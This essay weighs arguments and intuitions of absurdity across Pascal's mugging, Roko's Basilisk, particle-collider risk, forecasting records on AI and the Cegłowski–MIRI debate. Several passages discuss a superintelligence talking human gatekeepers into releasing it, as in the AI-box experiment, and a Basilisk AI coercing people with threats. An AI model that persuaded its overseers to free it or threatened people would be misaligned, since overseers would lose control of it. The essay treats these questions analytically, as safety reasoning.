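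Alexander changed his mind after reading other cranks. Each seemed to have proved his theory, but the theories were incompatible. Noah's flood, for example, could not have been a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that in ancient history, false arguments convinced him as easily as true ones, so finding an argument convincing was no evidence that it was true (a likelihood ratio of 1). He went back to believing the professors of archaeology. If somebody now shows him a brilliant argument about the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense but won't change his mind at all. He calls this attitude epistemic learned helplessness.

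Most people's judgement is probably a little better than that. Suppose a reader gives a claim a prior of 1 in 10,000, and that arguments of this kind convince her 60% of the time when their conclusions are true and 30% of the time when they are false. The likelihood ratio is 2, so finding the argument convincing raises the probability to about 1 in 5,000. She may find no flaw in the argument and still be almost certain that its conclusion is false. For an expert who was also convinced 60% of the time when the conclusions were true, but only 3% of the time when they were false, the ratio would be 20, and the same argument would raise the probability to about 1 in 500.

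Ten independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would multiply the reader's odds by 1,024 and raise her probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 9%. But arguments are rarely independent. Ten posts about the Basilisk that all assume the AI will follow a logical decision theory provide little more evidence than one.

A gatekeeper has even less reason to be moved by a convincing argument. A superintelligence that wants to escape will make a convincing case for its release whether or not releasing it is safe. The more persuasive it is, the closer the ratio comes to 1. The gatekeeper would learn more from evidence that the AI can't control, such as an outside team's tests of its behaviour.

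Alexander lists Pascal's mugging among the ideas he has never heard anyone refute coherently, but has never seen anyone live by either. He trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, but makes an exception for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He is glad that some people never learn to distrust their reasoning in this way. They are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but only they can discover when everybody is wrong about something.

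A law student who commented on the essay gives an example of someone correctly refusing to accept a convincing argument. In *Buck v. Bell*, the US Supreme Court upheld a compulsory sterilisation law, and the student found its supporters' arguments at the time very convincing. Only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. The student thinks Butler was right about this and wrong about everything else. If so, one can be right to reject an argument without saying what is wrong with it, but a habit of doing so is not very reliable.

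### When the reassuring argument may be wrong

Arguments that something is safe can contain hidden mistakes too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to believe after reading a careful scientific report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe, the probability that the reader needs is

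P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound),

where the vertical bar means "if".

Suppose a physicist calculates that an experiment has a 10^-12 chance of destroying the Earth. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that her argument is flawed, and if it is, the chance of disaster is 10^-4. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds 10^-3 × 10^-4, or 10^-7, to the risk. The total is about 10^-7, or 100,000 times her figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that her argument is flawed.

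One chance in 1,000 is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Experts make mistakes even when they know that lives depend on their work. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. They had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7, so the explosion reached 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

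The best comparison is with a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. One influential argument for its safety had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far higher than the risk of disaster it estimated, which was less than two in a billion per year. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap. The physicists had relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a very low risk.

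*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports an even smaller figure from a talk at Oxford, where the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Even if his reasoning was excellent, nobody can be that sure that an argument is free of mistakes.

William Flesch, quoted in *One Man's Modus Ponens*, makes the same point about an argument for God. The philosopher Derek Parfit had written that, if current cosmology is right, a universe suitable for life had less than one chance in a billion billion of arising by coincidence. He thought God's existence couldn't be that improbable, so even atheists should prefer God as the explanation. Flesch replied that the cosmologists are far more likely to have made a mistake.

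The formula therefore counts against extreme confidence in either direction. Suppose someone has an argument that AI is 99.9% likely to cause human extinction, the highest estimate mentioned earlier. If the argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and she would otherwise put the risk at 5%, she should put it at about 90%. If her argument were instead for LeCun's upper limit of 0.01%, and the other numbers stayed the same, she should put the risk at about 0.5%, 50 times his figure. Anyone who dismisses a danger because of an argument has to allow for mistakes in it, even when the argument is that the danger is too absurd to consider.

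Critics have objected that this reasoning makes every absurd danger worth worrying about, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks balance out. As with the mugger's threat, they may not balance exactly. A difference of 10^-20 in their probabilities matters very little when eight billion lives are at stake, though it would matter enormously if the number were 3^^^^3.

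Several independent arguments can also reduce the remaining doubt. Physicists who studied the risk from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black hole would evaporate. They added that if one didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced any dangerous ones. They also argued that if a black hole could swallow the Earth quickly, similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A disaster would require all three arguments to fail.

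The objections to the Basilisk work in much the same way. Suppose there is a 5% chance that people can check the AI's policy, a 20% chance that rival AIs don't cancel the threat, and a 30% chance that too few people would refuse to give in. If these are independent, there is a 0.3% chance that all three objections fail. If the Basilisk would then have a 1% chance of being real, its overall probability is three in 100,000. These numbers are invented, and the objections may well share a mistake, so nobody should put the probability at 10^-12.

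Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may also be flawed. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong, in which case readers should accept a report's estimate of one in a billion. If their method would have raised that estimate to one in a million, the 10% chance that they are right still raises it to about one in ten million.

### Doubting the facts, doubting the rule, and refusing to play

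When someone rejects an argument because its conclusion is absurd, she may mean that its factual claims are probably false, or that its rule for deciding what to do is wrong even if those claims are true. Or she may have no view on either and refuse to let people influence her with arguments of this sort. People call all three responses sanity checks, but they need different justifications and have different consequences.

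The natural response to Roko's argument is to doubt its factual claims. Its conclusion is a forecast, so someone who knows the subject and finds the conclusion absurd can lower its probability. That is enough unless she multiplies the remaining probability by an enormous harm.

Lowering the probability of the mugger's claim because it seems absurd is not enough, since he can offset any fixed cut by adding an arrow to his number. The cut would have to grow with the number, as the leverage penalty does. A feeling of absurdity doesn't grow that way, because a threat to kill 3^^^^3 people doesn't feel much sillier than a threat to kill 3^^^3.

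Yudkowsky refused to pay because he doubted the rule. He had already granted that the story was almost inconceivably improbable, but that hadn't solved the problem, and he wrote that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than pay. In *Pascal's Mugging* he inferred that his own mind must not work by the formal theory he had described, since he thought its answer was wrong. He then asked what standard he was judging that answer by, and thought that stating it precisely might give him a solution.

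This is a Moorean shift that relies on a verdict about what to do instead of a fact. Its weakness is that no later event can confirm the verdict. If Yudkowsky keeps his five dollars and nobody dies, a strict expected utility maximizer will not be surprised, because she also thought the mugger was almost certainly lying. She will still say that Yudkowsky took a terrible risk and was lucky, even though almost everyone who took that risk would get the same result.

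Philosophers also disagree about whether a judgement about one case should outweigh a general principle. *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* argues against the view, which it ascribes to Kelly, that people should keep the judgement and give up the principle when the two conflict. Every response to the devil's 50,000 offers seems absurd in some way, which suggests that neither always keeping the judgement nor always keeping the principle is safe. A person has to decide which absurdity is the least bad, and the one in the mugger's case is only one of those to compare.

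Someone can refuse to play without having an opinion about the facts or the rule. Yudkowsky wondered whether he had an instinct to resist exploitation by arguments that "anyone could make". A commenter on his post turned this into a policy, because if he took such threats seriously, anyone could control him by making a claim with a big enough number in it. Once word got around, he would have no acceptable options left. A bank clerk follows a similar policy when she never gives out a password over the phone, even if she thinks the caller is probably genuine. She can't distinguish honest callers from clever frauds, and giving in would attract more frauds.

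Such a policy can be sensible even when the argument it rejects is correct, so following it provides no evidence that the argument is wrong. A donor who refuses to give money to anyone who tells her the world is about to end will avoid many swindlers, but her rule gives her no reason to conclude that the world is safe.

A strict expected utility maximizer would not adopt this policy against the mugger, because she would accept any number of repeated losses. The policy is much more useful to a gatekeeper, who can decide beforehand that nothing the AI tells him will be enough to release it, and that he must pass any argument he finds convincing to other people who have time to examine it. He then doesn't need to win a debate with a superintelligence, though the delay may do harm if the AI really can cure cancer.

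### One argument against everything else

Someone who doesn't want to act on every clever argument or ignore them all needs a way to weigh an argument against her other beliefs. Karnofsky describes two in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, she builds a single model, makes her best guess at each step and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, she looks at the decision from several perspectives and limits how much any uncertain perspective can affect it, however extreme its conclusion.

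He imagines a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the lives that each saves per dollar and then corrects for her doubts. She halves the vaccine charity's figure twice. She cuts the space charity's by 95%, then 75%, then 80%, then another 95%, because the calculation is speculative, the organisation is less proven, experts are less favourable and such charities have a worse record. These corrections leave the vaccine charity with a quarter of its original figure and the space charity with 1/8,000 of its own. The space charity still wins if its original figure was more than 2,000 times higher, which it could easily be if it included everyone who might live in space.

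A cluster thinker does the same calculations but counts the space charity's result as only one point in its favour. She weighs it against the vaccine charity's better organisation, expert support and track record, which she is surer of, and chooses the vaccine charity. She would give an uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty no more weight than an argument that it is ten times as promising.

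Karnofsky defends the limit by pointing out how easily one bad guess can ruin a long calculation. Robin Hanson based a case for cryonics on ten propositions and gave each a probability between 50% and 80%. Multiplied together, they give a total between 0.1% and 11%. If just one of those probabilities should have been 10^-5, the total is at most about one in 750,000. Karnofsky adds that successful forecasters usually combine several models, and that if one model differed from the others by a factor of ten billion, they would suspect an error in its code.

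He claims that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, not to more accurate beliefs. Cluster thinking doesn't turn an uncertain probability into a low one, so he can tell someone that he sees no problem with her reasoning and still give it little weight. Even if nobody has found a mistake in her argument, she would have to make it less uncertain to change his mind. It is reasonable to ask this of the mugger, who can't do it, and of AI researchers, who can at least run experiments.

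Karnofsky concedes that the limit could make "this charity seems better run" count as much as "that charity's goal is 200 billion times as important", which would be a disaster if the second claim were true. He also gives no exact rule for setting the weights, so a cluster thinker can adjust them until she gets the answer she wanted, as Pascal could with his prior. He considers sequence thinking better for discussion and discovery because it makes assumptions visible and permits surprising conclusions. He has noticed that people who rely on it ask naive questions about unfamiliar subjects but eventually understand them more deeply, while cluster thinkers often have reasonable opinions from the start but improve less with study.

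Karnofsky mentions a related idea, common sense as a prior, from Nick Beckstead, one of the two philosophers behind the devil's offers. It means starting from what sensible people generally believe and moving away from that as far as the evidence requires. Unlike cluster thinking, it doesn't limit how much a single argument can change one's view, so a strong enough case for an unpopular conclusion will eventually win. But it is only a way of estimating the facts, so it doesn't block the mugger's argument.

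People at the other extreme think that intuition should give way to calculation. LessWrong users call this "shut up and multiply". On this view, a person who would pay $3 to clean one oil-soaked bird should pay more to clean thousands, even if she feels no differently about them. *One Man's Modus Ponens* quotes a commentator who asks why she shouldn't "shut up and divide" instead. If she won't pay anything to save thousands of distant birds, then paying $3 for the one in front of her is irrational. Her two attitudes are inconsistent, but she can't decide which to change by multiplication alone, because the calculation starts from her intuition that one bird is worth $3.

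The case for multiplying probabilities by payoffs is strongest when someone has measured both. If one relief programme reliably saves far more people than another for the same money, sequence and cluster thinkers will both choose it. In Pascal's mugging, the mugger invents the payoff and his victim guesses the probability, so it is much easier to defend limiting how much weight she gives the result. She should then apply the same limit to uncertain calculations whose results she likes.

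## How far a feeling of absurdity can be trusted

Someone who limits the weight she gives to uncertain calculations still has to decide how much weight to give her own sense that a conclusion is absurd. That depends on how often false claims seem absurd to her (the hit rate) and how often true ones do (the false-alarm rate). If 95% of false claims and 20% of true ones seem absurd, a false claim is 4.75 times as likely to seem absurd as a true one. If the false-alarm rate is 80% instead, the ratio is only about 1.2, and the feeling is almost no evidence against a claim.

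The table applies both alarms to 1,000 imaginary predictions, of which 100 come true.

| | Alarm that sounds for 20% of true claims | Alarm that sounds for 80% of true claims |
|---|---|---|
| True predictions that sound absurd | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| False predictions that sound absurd | 855 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
| Share of absurd-sounding predictions that come true | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Share of the other predictions that come true | 64% | 31% |

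Each prediction has a 10% chance of coming true before we know whether an alarm has sounded. If the worse alarm sounds, that chance falls only to 8.6%. Its silence is more informative, because predictions that don't set it off come true 31% of the time.

Both alarms catch the same 855 false predictions, so a person can't tell which alarm she has by remembering the nonsense she was right to laugh at. To find out, she would have to look at claims that turned out to be true and count how many she would have laughed at too.

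### True claims that people called absurd

In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that a feeling of absurdity misleads people when they know a law that should override appearances. Nearly everything falls, for example, but anyone who can do the calculation knows that a helium balloon will rise. The feeling also misleads people when they ignore studies because the result sounds wrong, and when they apply it to things that change too much for past appearances to be a guide. He puts the future in the last group, at least over periods of fifty years.

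One of his examples is the American inventor Lee de Forest, who faced a fraud charge in 1913 for selling shares in a radio telephone company. De Forest had said that a human voice could be sent across the Atlantic within a few years. His accusers called such statements "absurd and deliberately misleading". Engineers sent speech by radio from Virginia to Paris in 1915.

Albert Einstein made a similar mistake about physics. In the 1930s he pointed out that, according to quantum mechanics, measuring one particle seemed to affect another far away. He called this "spooky action at a distance" and took it as a sign that something was wrong with the theory. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg, quoted in *One Man's Modus Ponens*, says that physicists tested the idea 40 or 50 years later and the results vindicated quantum mechanics. Einstein understood physics as well as anyone alive, so ignorance of the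 subject doesn't explain his mistake.

Yudkowsky concludes that over the last few centuries, people who dismissed predictions as absurd did worse than they would have by saying "I don't know". A commenter on the post doubted this, because a list of absurd things that came true is "a highly self-selected sample". In terms of the table, the list includes the 20 or 80 true predictions that sounded absurd but omits the 855 false ones. Another commenter quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but "also laughed at Bozo the Clown".

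The disagreement is partly about what "absurd" means. A feeling of absurdity can be useful as weak evidence even if people who say "That's absurd!" are much too confident. One commenter gives the example of someone who calls a prediction absurd whenever she considers it 1% likely, but one in ten of these predictions comes true. A common way to score forecasters is to multiply the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. Compared with a rival who says 10% each time, she gains a factor of 1.1 on each of the nine failed predictions, or about 2.4 in all. She then loses a factor of 10 on the one that comes true, so over all ten she scores about four times worse.

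Conflict with a well-tested law is a better reason to reject a claim than strangeness. Yudkowsky notes that none of the 20th-century events that would have seemed absurd in the 19th century is known to have violated the conservation of energy. A commenter objects that nuclear reactions violate the law as physicists understood it in the 1850s, and that physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy. Even so, a physicist who used the law to reject every perpetual motion machine would have been right each time.

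### When an intuition deserves trust

A feeling of absurdity is an intuition, and psychologists know something about when intuitions are reliable. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements go wrong, while Gary Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions without comparing options. They compared their evidence in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and mostly agreed, though they had expected not to.

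Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that people develop reliable intuitions only when their surroundings are regular enough to provide valid cues and they have enough practice and feedback to learn them. For example, experienced nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. By asking them about particular incidents, researchers identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

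Someone who rejects an argument but can't fault any step needs the same kind of practice before her judgement deserves trust. People who forecast political events decades ahead don't have it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' long-term forecasts for years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think the task is impossible because history is too complex.

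Feedback can also teach people the wrong lesson. A physician in the early 20th century often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted.

Confidence doesn't indicate whether an intuition is correct, because correct and mistaken intuitions feel the same. Kahneman learned this as a young man in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training. He felt that he understood each candidate and could predict how well they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were practically worthless, but he felt just as sure afterwards.

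Expertise in one task also doesn't guarantee good intuitions in a related one. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed but bad at judging whether its shares are cheap. An AI researcher may likewise have much better intuitions about which experiment will work than about whether AI will one day kill everyone, because she finds out within weeks whether an experiment has worked.

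### Philosophers and the order of cases

Philosophers get a lot of practice at judging imaginary cases, but no later event shows them when they were wrong. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether the practice helps anyway. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, including 104 professors specialising in ethics, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

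Each participant read two stories, in random order, about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In one, someone can flip a switch to send the boxcar down a sidetrack, where it will kill one person instead. For the other story, half the participants read about pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path, and the other half read about pulling a lever to drop the victim in front of it. All participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

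The order of the cases changed the philosophers' ratings as much as everyone else's. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's earlier study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), had found that people were more likely to judge pushing a man and flipping the switch as morally equivalent if they read about the push first.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also varied the wording of a choice between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved and others read how many would die, although the outcomes were the same. In many earlier studies, people tended to choose the safe programme when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. The philosophers were no less susceptible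 to this effect than the other academics.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to consider other versions of each story and made them wait 15 seconds before answering, to give them a chance to correct themselves. This didn't reduce the effects of order or wording, and neither did familiarity with the cases or claiming to be an expert on them. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) says that later research has confirmed that order affects philosophers' judgments.

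The order of examples may affect judgements about Pascal's mugging in the same way. A reader who has just agreed that voting is worthwhile despite the tiny chance of deciding the election may find the mugger's argument hard to resist. If she hears about the mugger first, she may doubt the argument for voting. But in the 2012 study, the order affected judgements about the switch more than judgements about pushing the man. A verdict that stays the same when the order and wording change deserves more weight than one that doesn't, though people can be consistently wrong.

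### How disbelief about AI has fared

Forecasts about AI can be checked, at least over a few years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for predictions about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and the rest were "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their predictions with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are known. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the results AI achieved.

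| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the superforecasters' probabilities had been right, the chance of all four results happening would have been about one in 32,000, assuming the results were independent. They weren't, because faster AI progress in general would improve performance on all four tests, so this is closer to one large mistake than to four. Still, people with excellent records made it, and they erred toward disbelief. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating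 AI progress.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 600,000 tonnes for experts and 320,000 for superforecasters. So forecasters don't always underestimate technology, and a person who found these predictions absurdly optimistic would have been right.

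Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters also did no better than the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that never happened. Doubting dramatic change is therefore a sensible starting point in many fields, even though it worked badly for AI.

None of this settles who is right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and how high they thought the long-term risks were. So the people most worried about AI can't cite the olympiad result as evidence that their other forecasts are reliable, and the least worried have no better record to cite.

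### The case for judging from outside

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave the best-known defence of trusting a feeling of absurdity in his October 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He asks the audience to imagine visitors in robes and beads who say that a UFO is coming in two years. After an hour of discussion, their case seems irrefutable to a listener who takes the inside view, which means judging the arguments. If she takes the outside view, she notices that the visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and she concludes from everything in her experience that they belong to a cult.

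Cegłowski distrusts his own judgement of such arguments. He used to listen to a radio show about conspiracies while driving home at night, and sometimes pulled over, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He cites Alexander's essay on epistemic learned helplessness and says that reading about superintelligence gives him the same feeling. He thinks the movement resembles a religion from the outside, because its followers expect a godlike being and immortality, say that people must act now, and need money. He calls enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities "the hallmark of AI alarmism".

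MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) grants that weirdness is some evidence against an idea, but says it stops mattering much once someone has heard the arguments. Someone who bet against the Wright brothers because so many others had wrongly believed they could fly would have lost the bet. MIRI also imagines the agronomist Norman Borlaug predicting that he would save a billion lives. An outsider would have rejected this because almost nobody in history could truthfully say it, with no way to see that Borlaug was an exception. MIRI therefore distrusts objections that apply just as easily to true unusual claims as to false ones.

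It helps to apply the alarm model to each of Cegłowski's warning signs separately. If AI could kill everyone, the people warning about it would also say that the stakes were enormous and the matter urgent, and ask for money. These signs would appear whether or not the warning was true, so they count for little. A true warning wouldn't need a remote compound or followers who speak in unison. If a group cuts members off from critics or punishes doubt, that is much better evidence against its claims.

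MIRI's advice to go by the arguments works only for people who can judge them. Cegłowski argued that he and most of his audience can't. MIRI answers that the field also looks respectable from outside, and lists several eminent researchers. Such people would do better to look at evidence that doesn't depend on following a long argument, and there is far more of that now than in 2016.

Some of the evidence counts against Cegłowski, who argued that a superintelligence might be unable to talk humans into anything, since Stephen Hawking couldn't talk his cat into a carrier. MIRI replied that people are easier to persuade than cats because they act on abstract ideas, and that an AI could hire somebody to catch the cat. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that current models persuade people in text better than expert humans do, although the effects are modest and fade.

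Cegłowski was right that AI was succeeding by feeding huge amounts of data to fairly simple networks, not by redesigning itself. He took this as a reason for doubt, but systems built on such networks have since reached gold-medal level in mathematics. He also called the risk from AI "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026), which recommended the talk nearly ten years later, quotes this line without its last four words. The omission matters because researchers can now run experiments on how AI systems persuade people and behave under confinement. Part of his complaint still stands, since nobody can yet experiment on a superintelligence.

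### What the alarm is worth in each case

People have long experience of threats and bluffs. Someone who defies a threat usually finds out whether it was real, so she can learn that threats are often empty when nobody can check them and carrying them out brings no benefit. Her feeling that the Basilisk is a bluff draws on this experience and deserves some weight. The same isn't true of her feelings about whether a copy of her mind would be her, or about how an AI would reason about people who predicted it, because nobody has experience with either.

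Pascal's mugging seems like a scam as well as absurd. Yudkowsky suspects that people are especially sensitive to absurdity that suggests cheating. A man who says he saw a little blue man in the street is odd, but a man who promises that a little blue man will bring a pot of gold in exchange for someone's wallet is trying to rob them. People know a lot about strangers who make extravagant promises and want money, so the victim can trust her feeling that the mugger is lying.

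Her feeling of absurdity is a much worse guide to which rule she should follow for tiny probabilities. People get no practice with stakes like 3^^^^3 lives, and refusing to pay the mugger would probably feel right to her whether or not it was.

A feeling of absurdity is least reliable in the AI-box experiment. People who say "Nothing could persuade me to let it out" are predicting how they would react to an argument they haven't heard. Several gatekeepers who were sure of this gave in, and others held out but said it had been close. No gatekeeper has practice with a superintelligence, and practice with salesmen and friends doesn't help much, because people rarely write down beforehand what would persuade them and check afterwards.

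### Keeping the check honest

A person who rejects a conclusion as absurd should try to say which premise she suspects. If she says "people can't check what the AI would really do" instead of "the Basilisk is ridiculous", others can test her claim, and she would have to reconsider if it turned out to be false. If she can't name a premise, she can do what the researchers who questioned the nurses did: work through particular examples and notice where the argument begins to seem wrong.

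Kahneman and Klein recommend Klein's premortem, in which a team about to carry out a plan imagines that the plan has been a disaster and spends two minutes writing down why. People think of more criticisms when they treat the failure as certain. A sceptic could test her disbelief by imagining that the absurd claim has come true and writing down how. A believer could likewise imagine that twenty years have passed and nothing has happened, and write down why.

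It also helps to say in advance what would change one's mind. MIRI ended its reply to Cegłowski with five propositions and said it would be much more sympathetic to his view if it stopped believing any one of them. One is that an AI can become more powerful without becoming more benevolent. Another, which can be measured at least in principle, is that greater computing ability can feed back into self-improvement, with doubling times closer to weeks than to years.

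Newport also says, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, that he will start worrying about enclosures for tyrannosaurs once someone convinces him that "we’re actually close to cloning dinosaurs". That condition is better than a flat refusal to worry, but he doesn't say what would count as close. He supports his view by saying that the best coding models struggle to produce anything beyond basic demonstrations. Such evidence goes out of date quickly, so anyone who relies on it has to keep checking that it still holds.

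The next forecasts from the 2022 tournament come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A reader who finds either number absurd can write down her own now, along with her reasons, and compare it with the outcome. She can work out her false-alarm rate only if she also records the predictions that don't strike her as absurd.
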